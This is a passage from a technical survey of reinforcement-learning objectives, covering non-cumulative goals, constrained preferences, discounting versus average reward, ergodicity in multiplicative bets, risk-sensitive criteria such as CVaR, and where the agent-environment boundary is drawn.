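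One common form of compact memory is a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and sets the reward accordingly. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) addresses how to recover such a machine from observed behaviour. This problem has no unique answer because several machines can make the same policy optimal.

An owner could instead remember the last side and reward matches, leaving the robot's state as it was. This is an objective goal in Bowling and colleagues' sense, and the total reward then ranks the four policies correctly. But the robot's average reward for keeping left in X now depends on what it does in Y, so an algorithm that assumes a Markov decision process can go wrong.

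Enlarging the state also weakens the reward hypothesis. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) defines preferences relative to a chosen state system, which may be as large as the full history. Someone can then value the same future plan differently after a traumatic past than after an elating one. Once the state may contain the whole history, the first four axioms are enough to guarantee a reward. The hypothesis then holds for far more goals, but it no longer implies that anyone could compute the reward or learn from it.

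### Goals that are not sums

Some goals are functions of the rewards other than their sum. For example, the capacity of a network route is the smallest capacity among its links. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives Using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives a general way to convert such goals into sums, by making the new reward at each step the change in the quantity that the designer cares about. This is the same device as the history-dependent reward above, which raises the question of how much the agent has to remember to use it.

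A sum of rewards can express the capacity of a route's narrowest link if the state records one extra number, the lowest capacity so far. The first reward is the first link's capacity, and each later reward is the change in the lowest capacity. If the links have capacities 5, 3 and 4, the rewards are 5, −2 and 0, which add up to 3.

The agent needs that number to choose well. Suppose the first link has a capacity of either 1 or 5. The agent can then choose a reliable second link with a capacity of 2, or an unreliable one that has a capacity of 5 with 90% probability and 0 otherwise. After a first link of 5, the unreliable choice gives an average route capacity of 4.5 and the reliable one gives 2. After a first link of 1, the unreliable choice gives 0.9 and the reliable one gives 1. An agent that forgets the first link's capacity can't make the right choice in both cases. Nägele and colleagues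 found that earlier methods, which left out this memory, failed on a similar two-step problem.

They also treat the Sharpe ratio, a common measure of an investment strategy. It is the mean of the strategy's gains divided by their standard deviation, so it penalises erratic results. To compute it, the agent needs to remember only three numbers: the average gain so far, the average squared gain and the number of steps. For goals without such a short summary, the agent can store the full list of past rewards, but then the state grows with every step.

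In one experiment, agents learned to land a simulated spacecraft while limiting its top speed. Agents whose reward tracked the top speed consistently found a better trade-off between speed and landing performance than agents penalised for speed at every step.

The results for investment were less favourable. Agents traded eleven stock-market sector indices, using data from 2006 to 2021. The researchers trained them on five years of data, used the following year to choose the best one, and tested it on the year after that, for ten such periods. They compared the exact Sharpe ratio with an older approximation that can serve directly as a reward:

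| Average Sharpe ratio | Approximate objective | Exact objective |
|---|---|---|
| Training years | 10.51 ± 1.65 | 13.33 ± 1.14 |
| Year used to choose the agent | 1.43 ± 0.18 | 1.35 ± 0.15 |
| Test year | 0.53 ± 0.26 | 0.51 ± 0.09 |

The exact objective did clearly better on the training years but no better afterwards. The conversion worked as intended, since the agents did raise the quantity it was meant to capture, but they did so by fitting the particular years they had seen, which no choice of objective would prevent. The difficulty was in learning from limited data, so the failure is not evidence that the designer expressed the wrong goal.

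### Several goals at once

Memory does not help with every goal. Suppose an automated taxi can drive fast on a trip, which saves 10 minutes but carries a 2% risk of an accident, or slowly, which saves 4 minutes and carries no risk. The operator wants to save as much time as possible while keeping the expected accident rate at most 1%. The best policy is to drive fast on a random half of the trips, which saves an average of 7 minutes per trip with an expected accident rate of exactly 1%.

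Suppose the operator tries to produce this policy with a single reward that gives the taxi 1 for each minute saved and subtracts w for each percentage point of risk. Driving fast is then worth 10 − 2w and driving slowly is worth 4. If w is below 3, the taxi always drives fast, and if w is above 3, it always drives slowly. At exactly 3, every mixture of the two is equally good, including the forbidden policy of always driving fast. So no value of w makes the policy the operator wants the only optimal one.

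Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can reproduce the ranking of policies given by a combination of several rewards only if a weighted sum of those rewards gives the same ranking. A strict limit on one quantity is not a weighted sum, and neither is maximising whichever quantity is lowest or meeting as many targets as possible. The result resembles a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi about combining individuals' preferences into a group's preferences.

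The taxi operator breaks the independence axiom. The operator ranks driving fast below driving slowly because driving fast exceeds the limit, but ranks a half-and-half mix of the two above driving slowly all the time. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such constrained goals do not always fit their notion of a goal.

One could object that the operator is confused, because a passenger on a fast trip faces a 2% risk even if a coin toss put them there. I think this objection has some force when the limit is supposed to protect each passenger. It has much less when the operator answers to a regulator for the accident rate of a whole fleet, because the average is then what matters. Algorithms that handle such limits directly already exist, so the operator doesn't have to express the goal as a single reward.

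Fairness raises a similar problem. If a town can send its only snowplough north or south tonight, it may prefer to toss a coin, so that both districts have the same chance. A single reward function values the coin toss at the average of the two choices, so it can't rank the toss above both. A reward can work if the town wants each district to get its share over the winter, because the state can record how often the plough has gone to each and the reward can favour the less-served district. But if the town wants equal chances tonight, adding this record to the state doesn't help, because the preference is about the probabilities themselves.

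Other people put one goal strictly before another. For example, they want the safest policy and consider speed only to choose between equally safe ones. This preference violates continuity, because no gain in speed makes up for any loss of safety. A weighted sum of safety and speed still works fairly well in practice. With finitely many states and actions, a large enough weight on safety makes the right policy optimal. But any fixed weight will put some pairs of other policies in the wrong order, because a policy that is only slightly safer can be slow enough to score lower.

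### Goals with no common measure

All of these people can rank their options. A person can do this even when two goods lack a common unit, for example by always putting safety before speed. A person who has no ranking at all is a harder case. Bowling and colleagues mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of virtues such as justice and mercy, which may be incomparable.

A single reward can't express that two options are incomparable. It assigns each option a number, and either one number is higher, which means a preference, or the two are equal, which means indifference. Incomparability is easy to mistake for indifference. Suppose that a judge can't rank a just sentence against a merciful one. If the judge is indifferent, the judge will prefer a slightly better version of the just sentence to the merciful one. If the two are incomparable, the judge may still be unable to choose after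 the improvement.

The judge, like any agent in the same position, has to pass some sentence, but this does not show that the judge prefers the sentence they chose. A weaker requirement is that the reward agree with the comparisons the designer did make. Abel and colleagues apply this requirement to partial orders, which leave some pairs of policies unranked. A reward for the judge may exist under this requirement, but it adds comparisons that the judge never made.

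One can also give up completeness, as the economist Robert Aumann did in a 1962 version of utility theory. For instance, a designer could keep several reward functions and call one policy better than another only when it has a higher expected return under every function. This makes the designer's uncertainty explicit, but "maximise" no longer determines a policy when the reward functions favour different ones.

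### What the agent could have done

Some goals concern what an agent is able to do, whether or not it does it. For example, a robot told to "always be able to return to where you started" must keep a way back open but need not take it. It might follow the same path in two buildings and obey the instruction in only one, because in the other a door has locked behind it. Preferences over histories cannot distinguish the two cases unless the histories record the state of the door.

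Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal. Formally, the reward for a step also depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which determine what is possible. They proved that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal reward. No single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on what is possible makes no difference.

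The reward hypothesis claims that a suitable reward exists, so its defenders could accept a different reward for each environment. Skalse and Abate reply that a designer would then have to list every state from which the robot can return, and that reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody knows in that much detail. A designer with a map could still add whether the robot can return to what it observes, and an ordinary reward could then express the goal. Without a map, the robot must learn what is possible in its environment before it can evaluate its own behaviour.

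The extra trouble may be worthwhile. Skalse and Abate give the example of a robot trained in a simulation that underestimates some danger. Telling the robot to avoid states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves more room for error than telling it to avoid only the unsafe states.

### One discount for everything

The theorem allows the discount to vary from step to step, whereas most of the field uses a single γ. White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed discounts that depend on the transition. If a program plays one chess game after another, the discount can be 1 within a game and 0 between games, so rewards in the next game don't affect the value of a move in the current one.

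Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that discounts should be allowed to vary because a single γ cannot represent some reasonable preferences. His example is an agent that walks along a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths. Staying on the high path is worth 50, staying on the middle path is worth 0, and staying on the low path is worth 100. The agent can jump down one path at a time but can't climb back up.

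Suppose that an agent on the middle path gets 80 by jumping down at once and 70 by waiting one step first. With γ = 0.9, one step on the middle path must then have a reward of 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2, so staying there forever is worth −20 instead of 0. Suppose also that an agent on the high path gets 70 by going straight down to the low path and 60 by waiting one step first. By the same calculation, staying on the high path forever is worth −30 instead of 50. The high path should be better than the middle one, but it comes out 10 worse, whatever the value of γ.

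The value lost to a short delay determines the reward for a step, which in turn determines the value of staying forever. This no longer holds if the discount can vary. In the example, a discount of 0.875 on the middle path and 0.5 on the high path fits every number.

Pitis derives such discounts from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and three more. The first requires that two policies that produce the same behaviour from a state be equally good there. The second requires that a plan for what to do after the next action look equally good before and after the agent takes that action. The third requires that what happens far enough in the future stop mattering. His discount can exceed 1 on some steps, as long as there is discounting in the long run.

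Another of his theorems gives some support to using a single γ. If preferences satisfy his axioms and have an optimal policy, then for any γ below 1 there is a reward that makes the same policy optimal and gives every state the right value under that policy. But the formula for this reward contains the values of the optimal policy, so a designer has to solve the problem before writing down the reward. The reward may also rank the other policies in the wrong order, as it does on the cliff.

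Even a variable discount excludes some common preferences. Many people would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but once the 100 days have passed, they would take the $100 rather than wait another day for the $110. Behavioural economists call this pattern dynamic inconsistency. Bowling and colleagues mention it, and their fifth axiom rules it out by requiring that adding the same wait before both options does not reverse the choice between them.

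### Tasks that never end

When a task has no end, the total reward can grow without limit. Discounting keeps it finite, but one can instead maximise the average reward per step. If two policies have different averages, the one with the higher average eventually has the higher total, so Bowling and colleagues' theorem covers this case with γ = 1.

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that researchers should use average reward instead of discounted reward. Sutton co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes from within the tradition that made discounting standard. The criticism applies to tasks without an end, such as controlling the temperature of a data centre, and to agents that use function approximation, which means they compute their policy with a neural network or another compact formula that can't represent every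 possible policy.

Their argument begins with the usual definition of an optimal policy as one whose value is at least as high as any other policy's in every state. If the agent can represent every policy, such a policy exists. If it can't, there may be no policy that is best everywhere. Suppose that the delivery robot can't tell its two corridors apart, so it must keep to the same side in both. Keeping left pays 1 in X and nothing in Y, while keeping right pays nothing in X and 1.05 in Y. With γ = 0.9, the values are:

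| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep left | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.500 |
| Keep right | 4.97 | 5.53 | 0.525 |

Keeping left is better from X and keeping right is better from Y, so neither satisfies the usual definition. A robot that could tell the corridors apart would do best from both by keeping left in X and right in Y.

We could combine the two values by weighting the states, and Naik and colleagues consider the possible weights. If each state counts in proportion to the time the policy spends there, the discount does not affect how policies rank. The robot spends half its time in each corridor, so the weighted values are 5.00 and 5.25. Multiplying these by 1 − γ gives the average rewards, and this holds for any γ below 1. If only the starting state counts, keeping left has the higher value when the robot starts in X. Naik and colleagues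 reject this weighting because it gives too much importance to the beginning of a life that never ends, perhaps in a state the agent will never visit again. They say that any other weighting would add information that is not part of the original task.

Even so, discounted reinforcement learning is literally an optimisation problem, because J gives every policy a number and one can try to maximise that number within any class of policies. Naik and colleagues know this. They object that J is the wrong number to maximise in an endless task, which is a claim about what designers should want and is weaker than the title of their paper.

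They also claim that any objective which ranks all policies guarantees that a best representable policy exists, which isn't quite right either. Many networks can make an action's probability as close to 1 as we like but never exactly 1, so they can approach the best policy without reaching it. The problem affects the average reward just as much.

Their argument is stronger as an objection to common practice. They describe a task with a single choice, in which going left gives a reward of 1 at once and going right gives a reward of 2 after five steps. Suppose that either route returns the agent to the start after five steps. Going right then gives twice as much reward per step, but an agent that maximises discounted value always goes left if γ is below about 0.84. An engineer who chose γ = 0.8 only to keep the totals finite would therefore halve the agent's average reward.

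Raising γ towards 1 would solve this in principle. In any finite Markov decision process there is a critical discount above which the policy with the best discounted value also has the best average reward. However, this critical discount depends on how long actions take to have their effects, which the designer usually does not know, and many algorithms become unstable as γ approaches 1. Small changes in γ also have large effects near 1. Pitis points out that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant reward by more than 10%. Naik and colleagues accept that discounting may still be useful inside an algorithm whose real objective is the average reward. Many policy-gradient programs leave out part of the discount.

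A discounted objective makes the most sense for a task that might stop. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance of breaking down permanently after each step. Its expected total reward, without any discount, equals the expected discounted return with γ = 0.99 of a robot that never breaks down. Early rewards deserve more weight here because the robot is more likely to collect them, and the starting state matters because the robot can't start again after it breaks down.

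The average reward also has a weakness, because it ignores anything temporary. A policy that wastes its first million steps has the same average as one that performs well from the beginning, if they do equally well afterwards. Bowling and colleagues' way of comparing policies can separate the two, because the wasteful policy's running total never catches up. Irreversible choices cause more trouble. If a robot can fall into a pit and stay there, its long-run average may depend on where it started, and a designer who can't make it do well from every starting point must again decide how much each starting point counts.

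## What taking the expectation assumes

Taking the expectation, the E in the formula for J, involves several choices, including how much weight to give each starting state. J averages over randomness in the policy, the environment and the starting state (for a language model, the prompt). The result is a single number, so you can't tell from J alone which of these sources the variation in returns came from.

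Suppose one language model always solves half of the problems in a set and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half the time. Both have an average score of 0.5. A user who takes one answer per problem has no reason to prefer either model, but a user who can check several answers and keep a correct one would do better with the second. Some training objectives reward at least one success in several tries.

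Averaging over starting points can also favour a policy that is best for none of them. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that might work in a small town or a big city. Say one policy earns 10 in the town and 0 in the city, another earns 0 and 10, and a third earns 6 in both. If the two places are equally likely, the third has the highest average. Choosing it is sensible for a robot that can't tell where it is, but a robot that can find out should do so and then switch to the policy that is best there.

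### A bet with a rising average

The average is least informative when a few very large returns dominate it. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) gives a simple case. A player repeatedly bets all their wealth on a fair coin. Heads multiplies that wealth by 1.5 and tails by 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so expected wealth grows by 5% a round.

A typical player gets about as many heads as tails. A head and a tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, an average loss of about 5.1% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, mean wealth is about 131 times the original stake, while median wealth is about 0.005 times the stake.

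A player needs at least 56 heads in 100 rounds to finish ahead, and the chance of that is about 14%. About 1% of players do better than the mean. More than half of the mean comes from players with at least 71 heads, and fewer than two players in 100,000 get that many.

### Ergodicity

Peters and Gell-Mann object to judging such a bet by expected wealth. In their view, an expected value matters to a decision-maker in two situations. Either the decision-maker belongs to a large group that shares its winnings, or the average over many players equals the average that one player experiences over time. A quantity with the latter property is ergodic. For rewards, Baumann and colleagues write the condition as

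lim (1/N) Σⱼ rₜ⁽ʲ⁾ = lim (1/T) Σₜ rₜ⁽ⁱ⁾

The left side averages the reward at a fixed step t over more and more attempts j. The right side averages the reward over more and more steps of a single attempt i. If the reward in the bet is the change in wealth, the left side is positive and grows every round. The right side is 0, because a single player almost surely loses nearly all of the original stake, and that loss is averaged over an ever larger number of rounds.

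The condition concerns the average reward per step, not the total. A fair coin that gives a reward of 1 for heads and −1 for tails satisfies it, because every player's average almost surely tends to 0, even though the players' totals spread further apart over time. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) mistakenly list this case as non-ergodic in *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, but a theorem in their later tutorial implies that it is ergodic.

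The tutorial also gives conditions under which the two averages agree in the long run. There must be finitely many states, the reward must depend only on the current transition, and the policy must eventually settle into the same group of states from any start, without cycling through them in a fixed order. Keeping the water in a tank near a target level is one such task. The averages can differ if rewards depend on earlier rewards, if other agents keep changing the environment as they learn, or if the agent can enter a state it can never leave.

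Baumann and colleagues illustrate the last case with a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but goes through a crowd, where someone wrecks the robot on average once in every hundred trips. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route has the higher average for a single trip, at about 89 points against 80, but a robot that always takes it will almost surely be wrecked eventually.

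But the mistake in this example is looking only one trip ahead, not maximising the expected return. A robot that always takes the direct route collects an average of 8,910 points before someone destroys it, while a robot on the safe route keeps earning 80 points a trip. Over 23 trips or more, the safe route has the higher expected total. In the coin bet, looking further ahead makes the problem worse, because the mean and the median move further apart with every round. Switching to the average reward per step, which Naik and colleagues recommend for endless tasks, doesn't help either, because that criterion still takes the expectation first and so still favours staking everything.

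### Simulators and single deployments

Peters and Gell-Mann compare two ways of repeating the same bet. The player can stake a fresh dollar each round, so that gains and losses add up, or carry all the wealth forward, so that they multiply. The coin tosses can be identical in both versions:

| After 100 rounds | Fresh $1 stake each round | All wealth carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Mean result | gain of $5 | 131 times the stake |
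| Median result | gain of $5 | 0.005 times the stake |
| Heads needed to finish ahead | 45 | 56 |
| Chance of finishing ahead | 86% | 14% |

Training in a simulator resembles the first column. If a simulated car crashes, the program resets it, and the crash adds only one bad score among thousands. The average score over many attempts then approaches J, so J summarises the trainers' results reasonably well. Most training of language models on separate problems is similar, because a wrong answer to one problem doesn't reduce the reward the model can get on the next.

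A single long deployment can resemble the second column. Baumann and colleagues mention a passenger in a self-driving car, who gains nothing from the policy's high average over many journeys if this one ends in a crash. A program that deletes a company's only copy of its records changes what it can achieve at every later step, and nobody can reset the deployment.

Maximising expected return can still be appropriate when harm is irreversible. The designer can give a crash a large negative reward, which lowers the expected return of policies that crash often. But this works only if the designer anticipated the harm and judged its size correctly. Resets also keep training episodes short, so the way losses build up over a much longer deployment may never appear in the simulator.

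### What an algorithm learned from the bet

In their 2023 paper, Baumann and colleagues tested whether a standard learning algorithm falls into the trap. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, and let the agent choose what fraction of its wealth to stake each round. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the learned policy 100 times for 1,000 rounds, starting from a wealth of 100. They then repeated the experiment with other rewards:

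| Reward for each round | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Change in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Change in the logarithm of wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Change in a transformation learned from data | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The figures vary between training runs, but Baumann and colleagues report that training on transformed wealth consistently did better. The constant stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth is 25% of wealth, given by a formula gamblers call the Kelly criterion. This stake gives a typical growth of about 0.6% a round and a median wealth of about 49,800 after 1,000 rounds, so PPO did not find the best policy with this reward either.

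The agent trained on plain wealth had a lower mean as well as a lower median, although its reward was supposed to raise the mean. When Baumann and colleagues ran the same policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010. They explain that a few training episodes with enormous returns had taught the agent to value risky stakes, but the 100 test runs were too few to include another such episode.

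The usual estimate of J, an average over sampled attempts, is therefore unreliable when a few rare returns are extreme. Staking everything for 1,000 rounds has an expected final wealth of about 1.5 × 10²³, but the average over any practical number of test runs is almost always far lower, and it jumps when a lucky run appears.

### The reply from decision theory

In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli proposed judging a gamble by its expected utility instead of its expected money. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, doubling one's wealth raises utility by as much as halving it lowers it. Staking everything on a round then lowers expected utility by about 0.053, so someone who maximises expected utility refuses to do it.

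For a reinforcement learner, this means setting the reward to log Wₜ − log Wₜ₋₁, where Wₜ is wealth after round t. The intermediate terms cancel, as in the earlier conversions of history-dependent goals, so the return is log final wealth minus log initial wealth. The learner still maximises expected return, but with a different reward.

In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (Peters, 2011), he grants that his criterion is mathematically equivalent to Bernoulli's logarithm, but he disputes where the logarithm comes from. Peters and Gell-Mann argue that it follows from how the bet repeats, since a person who loses a house in one bet can't stake it in the next. Whatever the player's psychology, they would average the logarithm of wealth when bets multiply wealth, and wealth itself when bets add to it.

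Economists reply that the logarithm expresses one attitude to risk among many. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard problem, in which an investor divides money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with average return μ and volatility σ. To maximise long-run growth, the investor puts a fraction (μ − r)/σ² of their wealth into the risky asset. To maximise expected utility, they put in (μ − r)/(aσ²), where a measures their aversion to risk. The two fractions are equal when a = 1. With returns of 2% and 7% and a volatility of 20%, the growth-maximising investor borrows money to put 125% of their wealth into the risky asset. An investor with a = 2.5 puts in 50%, which is also rational under expected utility theory.

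In Peters's favour, the growth-maximising strategy will, with probability one, eventually overtake any significantly different strategy. According to Ross (1999), some writers concluded from this that any other choice was irrational, but the economist Paul Samuelson thought the result too weak to support that conclusion. Samuelson (1971), in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences of Investing*, argued against the belief that a long enough sequence of bets makes the logarithm a good substitute for any other utility. Even Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, concedes that the logarithm can lead to extremely large bets when a favourable opportunity is brief.

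Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, give an extreme counterexample with three rounds and a starting wealth of $10,000. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B multiplies wealth by 10 with a probability of 99.99% each round and otherwise multiplies it by 10^(−200,000). The player ends up with $10 million under B in over 99.9% of cases. Yet A has the higher average growth rate, because the logarithm of B's worst multiplier is so negative that it outweighs its tiny probability.

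A defender of growth rates could correctly answer that three rounds are not a long run, and that B would ruin most players over 10,000 rounds. But this implies that the right criterion depends on the number of rounds, so the designer of an agent with a fixed working life can't choose one using only results about infinitely many rounds.

Doctor and colleagues also reject the claim that expected utility assumes ergodicity. A person can weight the possible outcomes of a single decision by their probabilities without assuming that anyone receives the average. The usual justification for this weighting is the independence axiom, which concerns preferences between lotteries, not averages over time or people.

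Experiments on people have not settled the argument. Meder and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, found that participants chose roughly as if utility were logarithmic when gains multiplied and linear when gains added. Doctor and colleagues object that the gains were not fully multiplicative, because only 10 of a participant's 312 choices in each treatment, picked at random, counted towards payment, and because there was a cap of about $560. Even a cleaner experiment would only describe how people choose, which does not establish how a designer should make a machine choose on someone else's behalf.

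### When nobody knows the right transformation

Someone who knows the rules of the coin bet can work out that the logarithm suits it. In most tasks for reinforcement learning, nobody knows the rules that well. Baumann and colleagues' learned transformation, in the last row of the table, comes from a record of play. They plot the squared size of each change in wealth against the wealth at the time and fit a smooth curve v(u). The transformation is then

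h(x) = ∫ du / √v(u)

This stretches the scale where changes are small and compresses it where they are large, so changes in h are about the same size everywhere. In the bet, changes are proportional to wealth, so √v(u) is proportional to u and the integral gives the logarithm.

The method also helped on two standard control tasks when the researchers changed the equipment after training. It was slightly better at balancing a pole twice as long as the original, and much better at steering a jointed arm with one link made 50% longer. This is early evidence, since each method had only five runs, and it concerns robustness to changed equipment more than long-run growth. The method needs a full record of an attempt before it can update the policy.

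*Beyond expected value* (2025) avoids the transformation by adding the growth rate to the objective:

(1 − λ) E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] + λG

Here G is the growth rate of a single long attempt, estimated from the geometric mean of recent rewards, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary expected return. With λ = 1, the agent learns to win the coin bet.

Another remedy in the 2026 tutorial keeps the reward unchanged but has the agent face the same choice many times within each training episode, carrying its wealth forward. Suppose the agent can either keep its wealth or risk multiplying it by 1.5 or 0.6. An agent that maximises the expected result of one round takes the risk until the chance of losing exceeds 56%, but to maximise long-run growth it should stop taking the risk at 44%. Repeating the choice within an episode moves the learned policy's threshold from 56% towards 44%.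 Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have tried all of these remedies only in fairly simple environments.

### Putting risk into the criterion

A designer may dislike risk for reasons that have nothing to do with growth. Risk-sensitive reinforcement learning replaces the mean of the return G with another summary of its distribution. One common choice is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst share α of outcomes. It has a convenient formula:

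CVaR_α(G) = max over c of { c − E[ max(c − G, 0) ] / α }

The best c is the return at the upper edge of that worst share, and the expectation measures how far returns fall short of it. CVaR equals the mean return when α = 1 and approaches the worst-case return as α approaches 0.

Another choice is the exponential or entropic criterion,

J_β = −(1/β) ln E[ e^(−βG) ]

where β > 0 sets the aversion to risk. The exponential gives bad returns much more weight than good ones. For small β, the result is close to the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

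Suppose a steady policy returns 8 or 12 with equal probability, and a risky one returns 12 with a probability of 90% and −8 otherwise. Both have a mean of 10:

| Criterion | Steady policy | Risky policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 8 | 2 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 8 | −8 |
| Entropic, β = 0.1 | 9.80 | 7.06 |
| Entropic, β = 0.5 | 9.13 | −3.40 |

The steady policy scores higher in every risk-averse row, but the size of the gap depends on α or β, which the designer has to choose. CVaR also depends only on the chosen share of attempts, so doubling the returns of the luckiest attempts would not change it.

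A criterion that penalises risk can still be wrong for a task. When Baumann and colleagues applied the exponential transformation to the coin bet with a risk-averse setting, the agent learned to stake nothing, which avoids ruin but gives up all growth. Under the exponential criterion, the best stake is a fixed amount of money, however rich the player is. With β = 1, that amount is about 0.25, which is almost nothing for a player who starts with 100.

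### Plans that the agent will not carry out

The mean has a practical advantage over CVaR called time consistency. A plan that maximises expected return from the start also maximises it from every later state the agent might reach, so algorithms can work backwards from later states.

Suppose an agent judges plans by their average return over the worst half of outcomes. A coin is tossed, and heads gives a return of 20 and ends the attempt. After tails, the agent can choose a certain 4 or a gamble that gives 0 or 10 with equal probability. Before the toss, the worst half of outcomes is everything that can follow tails. The gamble averages 5 and the certain option gives 4, so the agent plans to gamble. Once tails has come up, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes is a return of 0, so the agent switches to the certain 4.

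The agent has abandoned its plan even though nothing unexpected has happened. The possibility of winning 20 changed how it ranked two options, neither of which involved the 20, and this violates the independence axiom. An algorithm that works backwards with CVaR would choose the 4 and never find the plan that was best at the start.

The agent can keep to the original plan by remembering the number c from the formula. If c = 10, the gamble after tails falls short of it by 5 on average and the certain option by 6, so the agent still gambles. The state then has to include c and the rewards so far, which is the same kind of extra memory that Nägele and colleagues use for goals that are not sums. Alternatively, the agent can apply CVaR afresh at every step and settle for the certain 4. It then never changes its plan, but it no longer maximises the CVaR of the whole return, and the quantity it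 does maximise is harder to interpret.

The entropic criterion avoids the problem when γ = 1. A reward r already received multiplies every e^(−βG) by the same factor, so it doesn't affect how the criterion ranks the options that remain. If rewards are also never negative, the criterion ranks policies the same way as an expected return with a reward of 1 − e^(−βr) and a discount of e^(−βr) at each step. Bowling and colleagues' theorem allows discounts that vary like this. With γ below 1, the effective β shrinks at every step, so the best action in a state may depend on how much time has passed.

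### Learning the whole distribution

Distributional reinforcement learning gives an agent the information it would need for any of these criteria. For each action, the algorithm stores an estimate of how likely each return is, for example as probabilities for a fixed list of possible returns, whereas an ordinary value-learning algorithm stores only the expected return. To update the estimate, the distributional algorithm takes the stored distribution for the next state, multiplies every return in it by γ, adds the reward just received, and moves the current distribution towards the result.

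The gamble from the first worked example pays 8 or 0 with equal probability at the third step, so this is the distribution of returns just before the coin lands. With γ = 0.9, the possible returns become 7.2 or 0 one step earlier and 6.48 or 0 at the start. The safe choice always returns 2.71. The agent's estimates therefore include the gamble's 50% chance of returning nothing.

The standard version of the algorithm still takes the gamble, because it picks the action whose distribution has the highest mean, here 3.24 against 2.71. Predicting full distributions can help the network learn useful features of its situation, but it doesn't make the agent cautious.

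A designer who wants caution can change that last step so that the agent picks the action whose distribution has the highest CVaR. For the worst half of returns, the safe choice has a CVaR of 2.71 and the alternative has 0. But in a task with several decisions, applying this rule in each state leads the agent to take the certain 4 after tails, because even a perfectly accurate distribution of future returns does not include the 20 it might have won.

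## What counts as the agent

An agent that maximises the mean and one that maximises CVaR judge gambles differently, but the formulas represent both as a policy π. People who use the formula for J usually assume that a fixed boundary separates the agent from its environment, and that J ranks every possible policy, including those that no available program could carry out. They also usually assume that choosing an action takes no time or computation, and that learning stops once the agent has a good policy.

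The definition does not account for the computation an agent needs to choose its actions. Chess is finite, so a best policy exists, but no computer can work it out. A program that takes a century to choose each move has the same expected return J as one that plays the same moves immediately, unless the designer makes the clock part of the environment.

### Two habits of the field

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, by Abel and colleagues, criticises two habits behind these assumptions, as well as the reward hypothesis. One habit, which they call the environment spotlight, is to model environments in detail and agents hardly at all. The Markov decision process is a standard mathematical model of an environment, but there is no equally good model of an agent. Q-learning doesn't qualify because it is one algorithm that an agent might run, whereas the Markov decision process describes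 a broad family of problems.

The emphasis on environments has given the field theorems, such as the one that every Markov decision process has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and does not change over time. The field has no comparable body of results about agents. Researchers struggle even to define the difference between "model-based" agents, which predict what their actions will lead to, and "model-free" ones, which do not. Abel and colleagues want a standard model of an agent that researchers might use to derive general laws about agents, if there are any. They would keep the Markov decision process as an important special case.

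It is less clear what such a model should contain. One candidate is Sutton's common model of the intelligent agent. Another is a function that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each action. This function covers every agent, but it omits memory and computing time, which distinguish a real agent from an ideal one. A model that included them would describe each agent in more detail but would probably fit fewer agents.

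The other habit is to treat learning as the search for a solution. A program that learns backgammon or Go plays a vast number of games until it plays as well as it can, and may then stop learning. This view fits naturally with the Markov decision process, which has an optimal policy to find. Abel and colleagues prefer to treat learning as adaptation, and study agents that keep improving. They quote Sutton and Barto's textbook, in which an agent maximises reward in the sense of always trying to get more of it, whether or not it ever reaches the maximum. Abel and colleagues admit that it is an open question how to measure an agent's progress without a solution to aim at.

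Their argument matters for tasks where no fixed policy that the agent could store is good enough. It is not an objection to fixed policies in tasks like Go, where a good one is attainable.

### Moving the boundary

Even the idea of a best policy depends on where we draw the boundary between agent and environment. Programs that play Atari games usually shrink each screen image before passing it to a neural network. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the shrinking can be counted as part of either the environment or the agent. This choice doesn't change how the program runs, but it can change the value functions.

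Suppose a robot inspects apples, half of them red and half green. Picking a red apple gives a reward of 1, picking a green one gives −0.4, and leaving an apple gives 0. The software converts each picture of an apple to greyscale, in which the two colours look the same, and a network then decides whether to pick the apple.

| | Conversion counts as part of the agent | Conversion counts as part of the environment |
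|---|---|---|
| States | red, green | grey |
| Value of picking | 1 for red, −0.4 for green | 0.3 |
| Best policy | pick only red apples | pick every apple |
| Expected reward of the best policy | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Expected reward of picking every apple | 0.3 | 0.3 |

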